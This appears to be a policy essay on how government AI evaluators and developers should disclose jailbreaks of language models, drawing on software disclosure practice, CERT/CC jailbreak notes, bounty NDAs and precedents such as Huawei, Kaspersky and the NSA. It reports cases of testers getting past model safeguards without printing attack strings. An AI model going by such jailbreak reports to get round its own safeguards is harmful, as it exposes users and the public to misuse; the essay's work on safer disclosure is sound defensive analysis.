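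Now suppose the model is closed. The institute sends the developer the full string on the first day, and the developer fixes the flaw within a week. If the year's 200 attackers are spread evenly, about four succeed in that week. That number stays the same if the institute also announces on the first day that the jailbreak exists, but it rises to about 12 if the institute publishes the string that day. This is still far fewer than the 200 who would have succeeded if nobody had told the developer. The real number would probably be higher than 12, because attackers would rush to use the string before the fix.

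The fix may also be incomplete. If a quarter of the attackers find a variant that gets around it, they can keep exploiting the flaw for the other 51 weeks.

| Successful attackers in one year (invented numbers) | Nothing made public | Existence announced | String published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, no new filters | 200 | 220 | 600 |
| Open-weight, 500 of 5,000 companies add filters after publication | 200 | 198 | 540 |
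| Closed, developer told on day one, complete fix after a week | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Closed, same fix, but a quarter of attackers get around it | 53 | 58 | 159 |

For the closed model, telling the developer prevents far more attacks than any public report could. For the open-weight model, most of the damage an institute can do comes from publishing the jailbreak string. In the last row, waiting a week to publish the string would reduce the number of attackers by only about eight, because most of the harm comes afterwards, from people who use the string to find a variant.

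## How does coordinated disclosure work, and does it fit jailbreaks?

When a developer can fix a flaw, reporting it privately usually protects more people than publishing it. Security researchers have handled flaws in ordinary software this way for decades. Some companies ignore a private report until someone sets a date for publishing it, so researchers keep the flaw secret only until a deadline.

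### From private report to public notice

Suppose a researcher discovers that a cinema chain's ticketing program lets strangers read other customers' card details. She writes privately to the company that makes the program, known as the vendor, and explains how to trigger the flaw. If the vendor doesn't answer, she can ask for help from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a unit of Carnegie Mellon University that has acted as a go-between since 1988. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report, decide whether to take it on and then contact the vendor. They decline some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack time.

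The vendor should acknowledge the report, so that the researcher knows someone has received it, and then try to reproduce the flaw. Its engineers follow her steps and see whether the card details appear. If they do, the flaw is confirmed, and the engineers can repeat the steps later to test the repair.

While the engineers fix the flaw, the embargo keeps it from the public. Organisations disagree about who else should know. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows early notice to anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, and to critical infrastructure operators it thinks are at risk. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for serious flaws, normally tells only the vendor, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

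After the vendor releases a fix or the deadline passes, CERT/CC publishes an advisory that names the affected products and tells customers what to do. The advisory includes the vendor's statement, even if the vendor disputes the finding, and credits the researcher unless she prefers to stay anonymous. The flaw normally also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that the vendor, its customers and the makers of security products know they are referring to the same flaw.

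### What a deadline does to a slow vendor

A vendor that ignores a private report saves the cost of a repair, and its customers never find out about the flaw. If the reporter sets a deadline for publishing the flaw, the vendor knows when its customers will learn of it.

For over a decade, Project Zero's researchers let vendors choose when to publish, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The researchers then set a 90-day deadline. By July 2025, the team had counted 2,131 flaws under that rule and published only 95 without a patch, so vendors had fixed about 95.5% in time. One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often.

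These are Project Zero's own figures, and a vendor may act faster for Google than for an unknown researcher. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over reports without a deadline. Part of the improvement may therefore come from vendors delaying other fixes.

Deadlines are getting shorter. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would cut its deadline in stages because AI helps attackers find the same flaws sooner and use a patch to work out an attack almost immediately. The team has also dropped the extra 30 days it gave customers to install a patch. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives a similar reason for shortening the company's deadlines for software flaws it reports to others.

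| Who sets the deadline | Ordinary deadline | If attackers already exploit the flaw | Other exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, patched or not | Usually earlier | Later if the repair means changing an industry standard or the core of an operating system |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days | Earlier if others have published the details or the vendor asks; rare extensions, mainly for hardware |
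| Anthropic | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest | 7 days | An agreed date for flaws that nobody can fix quickly |

The value of an embargo depends heavily on how likely outsiders are to rediscover the flaw. Suppose they have a 5% chance each month of finding it themselves. The chance that they find it during a three-month embargo is then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If the monthly chance is 30%, the three-month chance is about 66%, and the embargo mostly keeps the secret from people who would have used it to defend themselves. Cutting the embargo to one month lowers that risk to 30%.

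According to Silvanovich, vendors worried that an abrupt change would expose customers while companies were still speeding up their repairs, and that a company unable to meet a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is phasing in the shorter deadlines for these reasons.

### Jailbreaks that CERT/CC has handled

CERT/CC has already used this process for jailbreaks. On 16 December 2024 it told OpenAI about a ChatGPT jailbreak found by an outside researcher, Dave Kuszmar. According to *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), CERT/CC staff reproduced the jailbreak several times. CERT/CC published the note on 30 January 2025, 45 days after contacting OpenAI. It credited Kuszmar and reported that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, but it did not report how OpenAI had done so or whether anyone had tried a variant afterwards.

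CERT/CC handled a harder case in March 2025, involving two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' services with almost the same wording. It notified DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) came out on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days' notice, Meta had 38 and X had only 17.

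CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but the only vendor statement in the note is DeepSeek's. DeepSeek thanked CERT/CC for the report and promised to keep improving its protections, but argued that the reported problem was "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture.

Because of that distinction, the note's vendor table marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one of the jailbreaks, even though the note lists DeepSeek among the services on which they work. DeepSeek had called the flaw a jailbreak and disputed only what kind of flaw that was, but a customer who checked only the table would think that its model had resisted the jailbreak.

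### Where jailbreaks differ from bugs

The ticketing flaw is fixed once strangers can no longer read the card details, but a developer that blocks one attack string may leave dozens of variants working, and no test can show that none remain. In an older report on machine-learning systems, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted slow, partial fixes and recommended informing users as well as vendors. It also expected published attacks to be unreliable, but FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro almost always worked.

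An embargo that lasts until a jailbreak is "fixed" could therefore last forever, or end whenever the developer likes. Project Zero had a milder form of this problem with software, where it often took several messages to agree with a vendor on whether a flaw was fixed. Under its November 2026 rules, it still tracks repairs but publishes on a set date either way. A set date would suit jailbreaks even better, because it is harder to agree on when they are fixed.

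Project Zero defends publishing unpatched flaws on the grounds that a typical report covers only one part of an attack. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. An attack string, however, can be used without further work. If an institute copied Project Zero's rule and published everything after 90 days, it would put the same pressure on the developer but do much more harm. It could keep most of the pressure by announcing at the deadline that the jailbreak exists and whether the developer has responded, while withholding the string.

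Many jailbreaks also work on more than one company's models. Only the ticketing company can repair its program, but a jailbreak that works on seven companies' models needs seven repairs, and the danger lasts until the slowest company finishes. Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. CERT/CC accepts that risk, and for jailbreaks it probably has to, because telling only one developer would leave the others' customers exposed to a flaw that CERT/CC knew about.

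Open-weight models fit the process worst, because a repair can't reach copies that people have already downloaded. *Policy Pulse* notes that the same is true of versions that other people have retrained. CERT/CC allows extra time for difficult repairs, but more time won't help here. When a vendor won't fix a flaw, Project Zero usually publishes the technical details immediately, because the vendor has in effect decided that the flaw isn't a security problem. Applying that rule to an open-weight model would release the attack string for a model whose downloaded copies nobody can repair. An embargo would at least give hosting companies time to add filters.

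Jailbreaks also lack an agreed identifier. CERT/CC assigned its own reference numbers to its two notes but listed no CVE number in either. Someone who read about the GPT-5.5 jailbreak in April 2026 and the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks in July cannot tell whether any of them were the same. If developers and institutes used shared numbers, an institute could report that a numbered flaw still worked on a newer model without describing it again.

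### Which developers accept reports

*From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI, considers how to adapt software disclosure to AI. According to Professional Security, it proposes principles for Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes, which pay for reports, and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. The post draws on the NCSC's guidance for software and AISI's experience judging a public contest to break AI agents.

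Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the advice. Developers should define what counts as a successful bypass, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers. The two bodies warned that sorting reports takes a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. They left open how to handle attacks that transfer between models, how to judge severity, and how public the programmes should be. An evaluator with a jailbreak that works on both an American and a Chinese model most needs answers to those questions.

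*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks.

The companies that build models did better than the whole sample, which includes many firms that only sell AI products. Only 8% of these model providers had no channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws. But only 27% of the policies that dealt with AI accepted reports of jailbreaks, compared with 90% for model extraction, in which an outsider steals a working copy of the model.

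*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found much the same among the leading developers almost a year later. It reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

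Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. AISI's experience supports both positions. One of its reports led Anthropic to restructure its filters, but its testers broke GPT-5.6 in every round. Google may be right that individual reports will never eliminate jailbreaks, but that is a weak reason for not providing a way to submit them.

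### The case against non-disclosure agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave direct much of their criticism at the two companies that do accept reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing "even resolved" jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, and OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, findings and communications. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models can't be sure that the agreement allows them to warn the others.

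A software embargo normally ends after a few months, but these agreements have no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers must choose between permanent silence and posting the jailbreak on social media, which is worse for everyone except attackers. Their proposal would still keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but it would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and allow them to tell governments and other affected developers.

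The exception for governments matters to state evaluators because someone who has signed one of these agreements may not be free to tell CAISI or AISI about a jailbreak, even if the institute is about to test the same model.

Both men have a professional interest in the subject, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. One unanswered email is also weak evidence about a company. Their criticism of the agreements is stronger, because it rests on the companies' own terms and because Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model does not require such an agreement. That programme lets researchers warn other companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

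### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standard reports to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave develop the idea into an independent clearing house. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, grade them against a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund provided by developers, and release statistics on how often testers break each model and how long fixes take.

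Those statistics would also make selective publication harder, provided that the clearing house counted American and Chinese models in the same way.

The plan has two weaknesses. A collection of working jailbreaks would be a valuable target for theft, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say which governments are "relevant". If the clearing house sent a jailbreak of a Chinese model to the US government but not the Chinese government, American agencies would have a working attack on a foreign product, and Chinese developers would have a reason not to take part. If it told every government, many more agencies could use the jailbreak before the developer fixed it. Telling governments only that a jailbreak exists would reduce this danger, but an agency that needed to test its own systems would want more detail.

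The United States is trying something similar for software flaws with a programme called Gold Eagle. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

A smaller version of the jailbreak clearing house already exists as a demonstration. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that the organisations receiving reports don't pass them on by default. A researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to tell a dozen organisations about one flaw, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

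Their tool, FLARE-AI, replaces those forms with one. It requires at least six pieces of information, suggests recipients based on the answers, and produces a machine-readable report. One recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts will review the reports and, where they see fit, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue CVE numbers for AI flaws, which could supply the missing identifier.

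When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors CERT/CC's published notes. In September, it stopped sharing CERT/CC's reporting platform and moved to its own, which anyone reporting to CISA now has to use (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*).

### Can a foreign government reach Chinese developers?

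CERT/CC, which the American government sponsors, contacted DeepSeek on 6 March 2025 and received a written reply dated 27 March. So if CAISI didn't write to DeepSeek before publishing its first report six months later, the reason can't have been that Chinese developers never answer.

The reply doesn't show that DeepSeek would fix a reported flaw. The company disputed what kind of flaw it was and promised only general improvement, and a published jailbreak for one of its older models still worked on V4 Pro a year later. But DeepSeek is the only one of the seven companies whose statement is on the public record.

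It is less clear how an institute would reach Moonshot AI, Z.ai or Alibaba. CERT/CC does not list any of them as notified in 2025, and Longpre and colleagues consulted no Chinese developers. Each company may still have a security contact that would accept a jailbreak report. If an institute can't find one, it can ask CERT/CC to contact the company, since CERT/CC takes reports about any company's systems. The institute can also warn the websites that distribute the weights and the companies that host the model.

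Project Zero has tried a way to alert downstream companies even if the vendor doesn't respond. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would publish the names of the vendor and product, the report date and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. It would withhold technical details to avoid helping attackers. The main aim was to reach companies that build the flawed software into their own products and might otherwise hear nothing until the deadline. Companies that host a Chinese open-weight model are in the same position, and a similar notice would let them know to ask the developer or the institute about the upcoming disclosure.

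## How have governments handled flaws in foreign technology before?

Governments were deciding what to say about flaws in imported technology long before they tested AI models. Britain published yearly findings on telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and Germany warned the public about a Russian antivirus program even though it had found no flaw in it. Some governments also had to choose between fixing a flaw and using it for spying. In 2020 the US National Security Agency (NSA) disclosed a flaw in Windows that it could have kept secret, and since 2021 China has made companies report flaws in their products to the state within two days. In December 2026 a similar dispute broke out in the United States over weaknesses that AI models had found in encryption.

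### Britain's yearly reports on Huawei

Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement with the British government to manage the risk of using Huawei equipment in national phone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They examined Huawei's products and sent their findings directly to the company's developers, who could repair flaws, to the phone companies, which could work around them, and to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

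In 2014 the government added an oversight board, which reported every year. The head of the NCSC chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. In its 2017 report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, the board still considered the risks sufficiently mitigated. By March 2019 it described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, as the law firm Skadden (2019) reported. The board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

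The board published enough for readers to see what was wrong. It explained in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* that it needed technical detail to justify lowering its level of assurance, and to help phone companies without a seat on the board understand their risks. In one product, for example, it counted 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. An engineer could infer from this that Huawei had lost track of its own code and might miss some copies when fixing a flaw in OpenSSL, but an attacker still wouldn't know how to break into anything. The board decided it didn't need a confidential annex, so the public could read its full analysis.

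Readers of these reports had some protections that readers of CAISI's reports lack. The centre couldn't easily look only at the worst Huawei products, because it aimed to examine every relevant one in Britain at least once every two years. It completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and 42 in 2019. The board's members, including the Huawei executive, agreed the 2019 and 2020 reports unanimously, and a company has little reason to endorse false criticism of its own work. Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters, but the audit didn't cover pressure from the British government.

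The scrutiny improved Huawei's products slowly, if at all. In 2019 the board found "no material progress" on earlier problems, and its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* found "limited progress". A later report praised considerable progress in some areas but found "no overall improvement" over three years, according to Total Telecom. In July 2020 the government, without input from the board, told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had. It acted mainly because new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its suppliers, which would make its products much harder to assess.

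The Huawei reports show that a government can publish harsh findings about a foreign company for years, with the company taking part, without ever publishing a way to attack its products. But Huawei had a strong reason to cooperate, because it wanted to keep selling to British phone companies. Z.ai and DeepSeek don't need anyone's permission to offer their models for download in Britain. Britain also had no such centre for Nokia or Ericsson, Huawei's main rivals, so readers couldn't tell whether Huawei's code was worse than theirs. CAISI's comparisons have faults, but they at least include models from more than one country.

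### Germany's warning about Kaspersky

On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2022) warned against using antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The BSI had not found a flaw in the software, but it argued that a Russian company might carry out attacks itself, that the Russian state might force it to, or that someone might spy on the company and misuse its products without its knowledge. In answers to common questions, the BSI explained that users have to be able to trust the maker of antivirus software because the software has deep access to their computers.

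In a two-page warning, Germany told users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software, but carefully, so that they didn't weaken their defences. Kaspersky replied that the decision was "made on political grounds", according to Tech Newsday's *Germany Warn Users Not To Use Russian Anti-virus Software* (2022).

The BSI relied on section 7 of its governing law, which allows it to warn the public about security gaps in products. It must normally inform the manufacturer in good time before publishing a warning, and it must publicly correct any wrong information without delay. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) pointed out that the BSI had issued the warning without proof of a concrete threat, and that it was unclear which part of section 7 the agency was using.

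Kaspersky asked the Cologne Administrative Court for an emergency order against the warning. The court refused on 1 April, and the Higher Administrative Court in Münster rejected the company's appeal on 28 April. The law requires "sufficient indications" of danger, and the judges held that the BSI could meet this standard without showing that anyone had misused Kaspersky's software. They also read "security gap" broadly, reasoning that antivirus software has such wide access that it creates one whenever users can no longer rely on its maker. They accepted as evidence Russia's record of cyberattacks, its threats against Western countries and the risk that it would pressure a company with important operations there. Kaspersky had moved some data processing to Switzerland, but the judges didn't think this removed the danger.

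These were rulings on urgent requests, not full trials. In June the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear Kaspersky's complaint because the company hadn't yet exhausted the ordinary courts. The broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk later reported, citing internal documents, that political considerations had played a part in the BSI's deliberations. The courts had found the warning lawful on the evidence, but the documents gave people who already suspected a political motive another reason to distrust it.

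### Distrusting a vendor and finding a flaw

The BSI's warning about Kaspersky is a poor model for reporting jailbreaks because it concerned what the company might do under pressure from the Russian government. Readers could not test that claim, and Kaspersky could not resolve the concern by changing its software. When an evaluator reports a jailbreak, other people can try it on the model, and the developer can retrain the model to resist it.

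Warning about a vendor also carries little of the risk of reporting a flaw. Attackers couldn't exploit the news that the BSI distrusted Kaspersky, so the agency didn't have to keep anything secret until a fix was ready. It did have to take care to be fair, because a warning can ruin a company's business in a country and the company can do very little to get it withdrawn.

A jailbreak test can't establish whether a vendor is trustworthy. CAISI's 94% figure is good evidence that DeepSeek trained its model to refuse too little, but companies in any country can be careless, and the figure doesn't show that DeepSeek would sabotage its customers or hand their data to the Chinese state. When the Huawei board reported bad engineering, it added that it didn't suspect state interference. Howard Lutnick didn't separate the two issues when he took CAISI's scores as proof that relying on foreign AI is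 dangerous. An evaluator with reasons to distrust a company could publish them separately, with supporting evidence, so that readers don't mistake a test score for proof of bad intentions.

How well the BSI's reasoning applies to AI depends on how people use the model. Kaspersky's software stayed connected to the company and received regular updates, so the Russian state could have used the company to reach its customers' computers. A business that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers has no such connection, so Beijing couldn't order DeepSeek to change that copy. Someone could have trained hidden behaviour into the model before its release, but an evaluator can at least look for that. A Chinese phone app that sends conversations back to its developer is much closer to the Kaspersky case, and an AI agent that a Chinese company operates and that has access to a user's email and files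 is closer still.

### The Windows flaw that the NSA gave up

In the winter of 2019–20 the NSA found a flaw in the part of Windows 10 that checks digital certificates, which computers use to confirm who made a program or runs a website. An attacker could have used it to make a malicious program look as if it came from a trusted company. The flaw would have been useful for the NSA's own hacking, but the agency privately reported it to Microsoft.

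Microsoft released a patch on 14 January 2020 and said it had seen no attacks using the flaw. The NSA published its own advisory the same day and let Microsoft credit it with finding the flaw, which an NSA official described as a first. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave civilian government departments ten business days to install the patch. The NSA had predicted in its advisory that skilled attackers would understand the flaw very quickly, and independent researchers produced working demonstrations within about two days.

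The NSA had handled an earlier Windows flaw differently. It spied with that one for more than five years, according to the Washington Post, and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool it had built to exploit the flaw. Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted the tool online in April. In May, criminals used it in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. Many of the victims hadn't installed the repair. An evaluator with a large collection of working jailbreaks would also risk having them stolen and used in attacks.

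The NSA could be fairly open in 2020 because every Windows user could install a fix on the day the agency published. An institute that finds a jailbreak in a closed model can work in much the same way, and AISI roughly does. No such fix ever becomes available for an open-weight model. Microsoft is also an American company that the NSA has dealt with for decades. The case shows that a spy agency will sometimes disclose a flaw it could have used in order to protect its own country's computers, but not that it would do the same for a company in Beijing.

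### How spy agencies decide what to keep

The United States and Britain both have an equities process, a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the American rules in November 2017. Under them, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, and other agencies have five business days to say whether they have a stake in it. The agencies involved, including Commerce, Homeland Security, State and the CIA, try to agree, and can vote if they don't. If they choose disclosure, the vendor should be told about the flaw within seven business days where possible. Every year, they review any flaws they have kept secret.

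The American rules list four groups of considerations:

- Defence: how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it, and whether the vendor can produce a repair that customers will actually install.
- Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations: how valuable the flaw is, and whether the agencies have another way to get the same information.
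- Commerce: what would happen to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge of the flaw came out.
- International partners: what would happen to relations with other governments.

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, published its own process in November 2018. The process presumes that disclosure is in the national interest, so officials must justify keeping a flaw secret. They consider whether anyone can fix the flaw or reduce its effects, how much the agencies need it, and how much damage it could do if somebody else found it. At least once a year, they review every flaw they have kept secret.

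Outsiders can't easily check whether either government follows its rules. The United States says it released 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had earlier decided to keep. It didn't say how many it was still keeping, so outsiders can't work out what share it releases. Similarly, readers can't judge an evaluator's published failures without knowing how many models it tested.

Neither process mentions AI models, and jailbreaks don't fit neatly into the American one. Its rules exclude misuse of a product's available features to make it behave in non-standard ways, which fairly describes many jailbreaks. But a developer could argue that a model's refusals are a security control, and that a way past them is a flaw like any other. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which takes part in the process, so whether jailbreaks count as flaws could decide whether the NSA gets a say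 over CAISI's findings.

The NSA would probably have little use for most jailbreaks, because it employs people who are very good at writing exploits. But if officials in Beijing let a Chinese company's agent read their email, a reliable way to hijack that agent would be very useful to American intelligence. The flaw would also endanger American companies that use the same agent, so the government would fully face the usual conflict between keeping a flaw secret for spying and disclosing it for defence. An evaluator that keeps quiet about a hijacking flaw in a foreign agent therefore invites more suspicion than one that keeps quiet about a jailbreak.

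### China's two-day rule

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and the national computer emergency centre.

Some of the rules resemble good practice elsewhere. Companies must keep a channel open for reports and repair flaws promptly. People who publish a flaw must not exaggerate the danger or release tools made for exploiting it. They must publish a remedy at the same time, and they generally can't publish before the company has a repair. They also can't disclose an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

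Chinese companies soon saw that the government took reporting seriously. In November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging program used in a vast number of products. The engineer privately told the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as coordinated disclosure recommends. In December the ministry suspended a security partnership with the company for six months because it hadn't promptly told the ministry too.

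Western researchers worry about how the Chinese state uses flaws reported to it before they are fixed. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, traced how reports could travel from the ministry's database to the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese spy agency. This is evidence that the agency had an opportunity to exploit reported flaws, but it is hard for outsiders to prove that a particular attack began with a particular report.

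Under these rules, a private message from CAISI or AISI to DeepSeek may not stay private. If a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability in a network product, which is uncertain, DeepSeek would have to report it to the Chinese government within two days. In most cases this would do little harm, because hackers linked to the Chinese state already use DeepSeek's models with ease, and the state could test a Chinese model whenever it wanted. The danger is greater if the message describes a hijacking attack on an agent that people outside China use, or a jailbreak that also works on American models. In those cases, an institute could first warn the other affected developers, and send the Chinese company only what it needs to fix its own product.

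The limit on sharing abroad also affects reports from China about foreign models. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a jailbreak in one of Anthropic's models could tell Anthropic, because it made the product, but telling AISI might break the law. If the same jailbreak worked on five companies' models, the researcher could write to all five, but might not be able to ask a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC to notify them.

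### The dispute over AI and encryption

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, during testing, unreleased models at both companies had found flaws in some of the encryption methods that internet users rely on (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings, declined to publish their methods, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

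Anthropic seems to have published more freely before, when readers couldn't yet use the results to harm anyone. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic published theoretical results about lattices, the mathematics behind some newer encryption, after showing them to outside cryptographers and the government. An evaluator could follow the same principle with jailbreaks, but it would be harder because a jailbreak for an old model may work on a new one.

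What the government asked the companies to do is disputed. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, in a story The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. VandeHei (2026) also reported the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, but thought it unclear whether every company had complied. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause. On 8 December the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026).

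Reuters' sources also said that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, limits on what commercial users could do, and a "first look" for itself at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether the first look would be a formal requirement. If it became one, it would resemble China's two-day rule, because both would let a government with spies learn of a flaw before most of the people it endangers. American officials would then find it harder to object when DeepSeek has to report a flaw to Beijing.

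People who favour restrictions have a serious argument. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption "a little bit of special case" and said the government was right to decide how such research proceeds. Critics doubt that a pause would help. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts said controls would harm national security. How much a pause would help depends on how close rival researchers are to the same discoveries, which the public can't judge.

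The government's public warnings were also badly coordinated. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The agencies didn't name the affected methods, so businesses couldn't tell whether their own systems were at risk. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. The two descriptions may not strictly contradict each other, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but worried businesses could hardly be expected to make that distinction.

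The type of encryption that was weak stayed secret for less than a week. The NSA had published guidance telling operators of sensitive government systems which encryption methods to remove, and the programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list that the discovery probably affected common forms of elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much web traffic. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts that the New York Times reported on 7 December that elliptic-curve cryptography was the target. Foreign intelligence services could read the same guidance as Valsorda, so withholding the name probably confused ordinary users more than it hindered spies. The companies still hadn't published the method of attack, which would have helped attackers much more than the name.

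An evaluator that reports a jailbreak can avoid part of this problem by naming the model and withholding the attack string. Customers then know whether the warning applies to them. But the evaluator has to check its advice for clues, because a recommendation to block a particular kind of request can reveal how the jailbreak works.

Long secrecy is easier to defend for a flaw in encryption than for one in an AI model. No single company can repair elliptic-curve cryptography for everyone, so it has to be replaced in a huge number of systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. The developer of a closed model can often block a reported jailbreak within days, so an evaluator that stayed silent for months would need a better reason than the developer's convenience.

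The dispute also raised the question of which agency should speak for the government. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, should do so, not the NSA, which much of the field mistrusts. NIST (2026) posted a short statement on 3 December, but Soghoian complains that it named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the secret findings. CAISI is part of NIST, and VandeHei reports that the companies told both CAISI and the NSA about their progress. CAISI could therefore be the civilian voice that Soghoian wants for AI models. It would be less convincing in that role if foreign developers had reason to think anything they discussed with CAISI went to the NSA first.

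## How serious must a jailbreak be before a government acts on it?

On 11 June 2026, US officials heard that researchers had got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had released two days earlier. By the next evening, the government had restricted the model so tightly that Anthropic took it offline worldwide. Neither side had an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify such restrictions. Two scales for judging severity followed within weeks, one from the think tank CNAS and one from Anthropic and several other companies.

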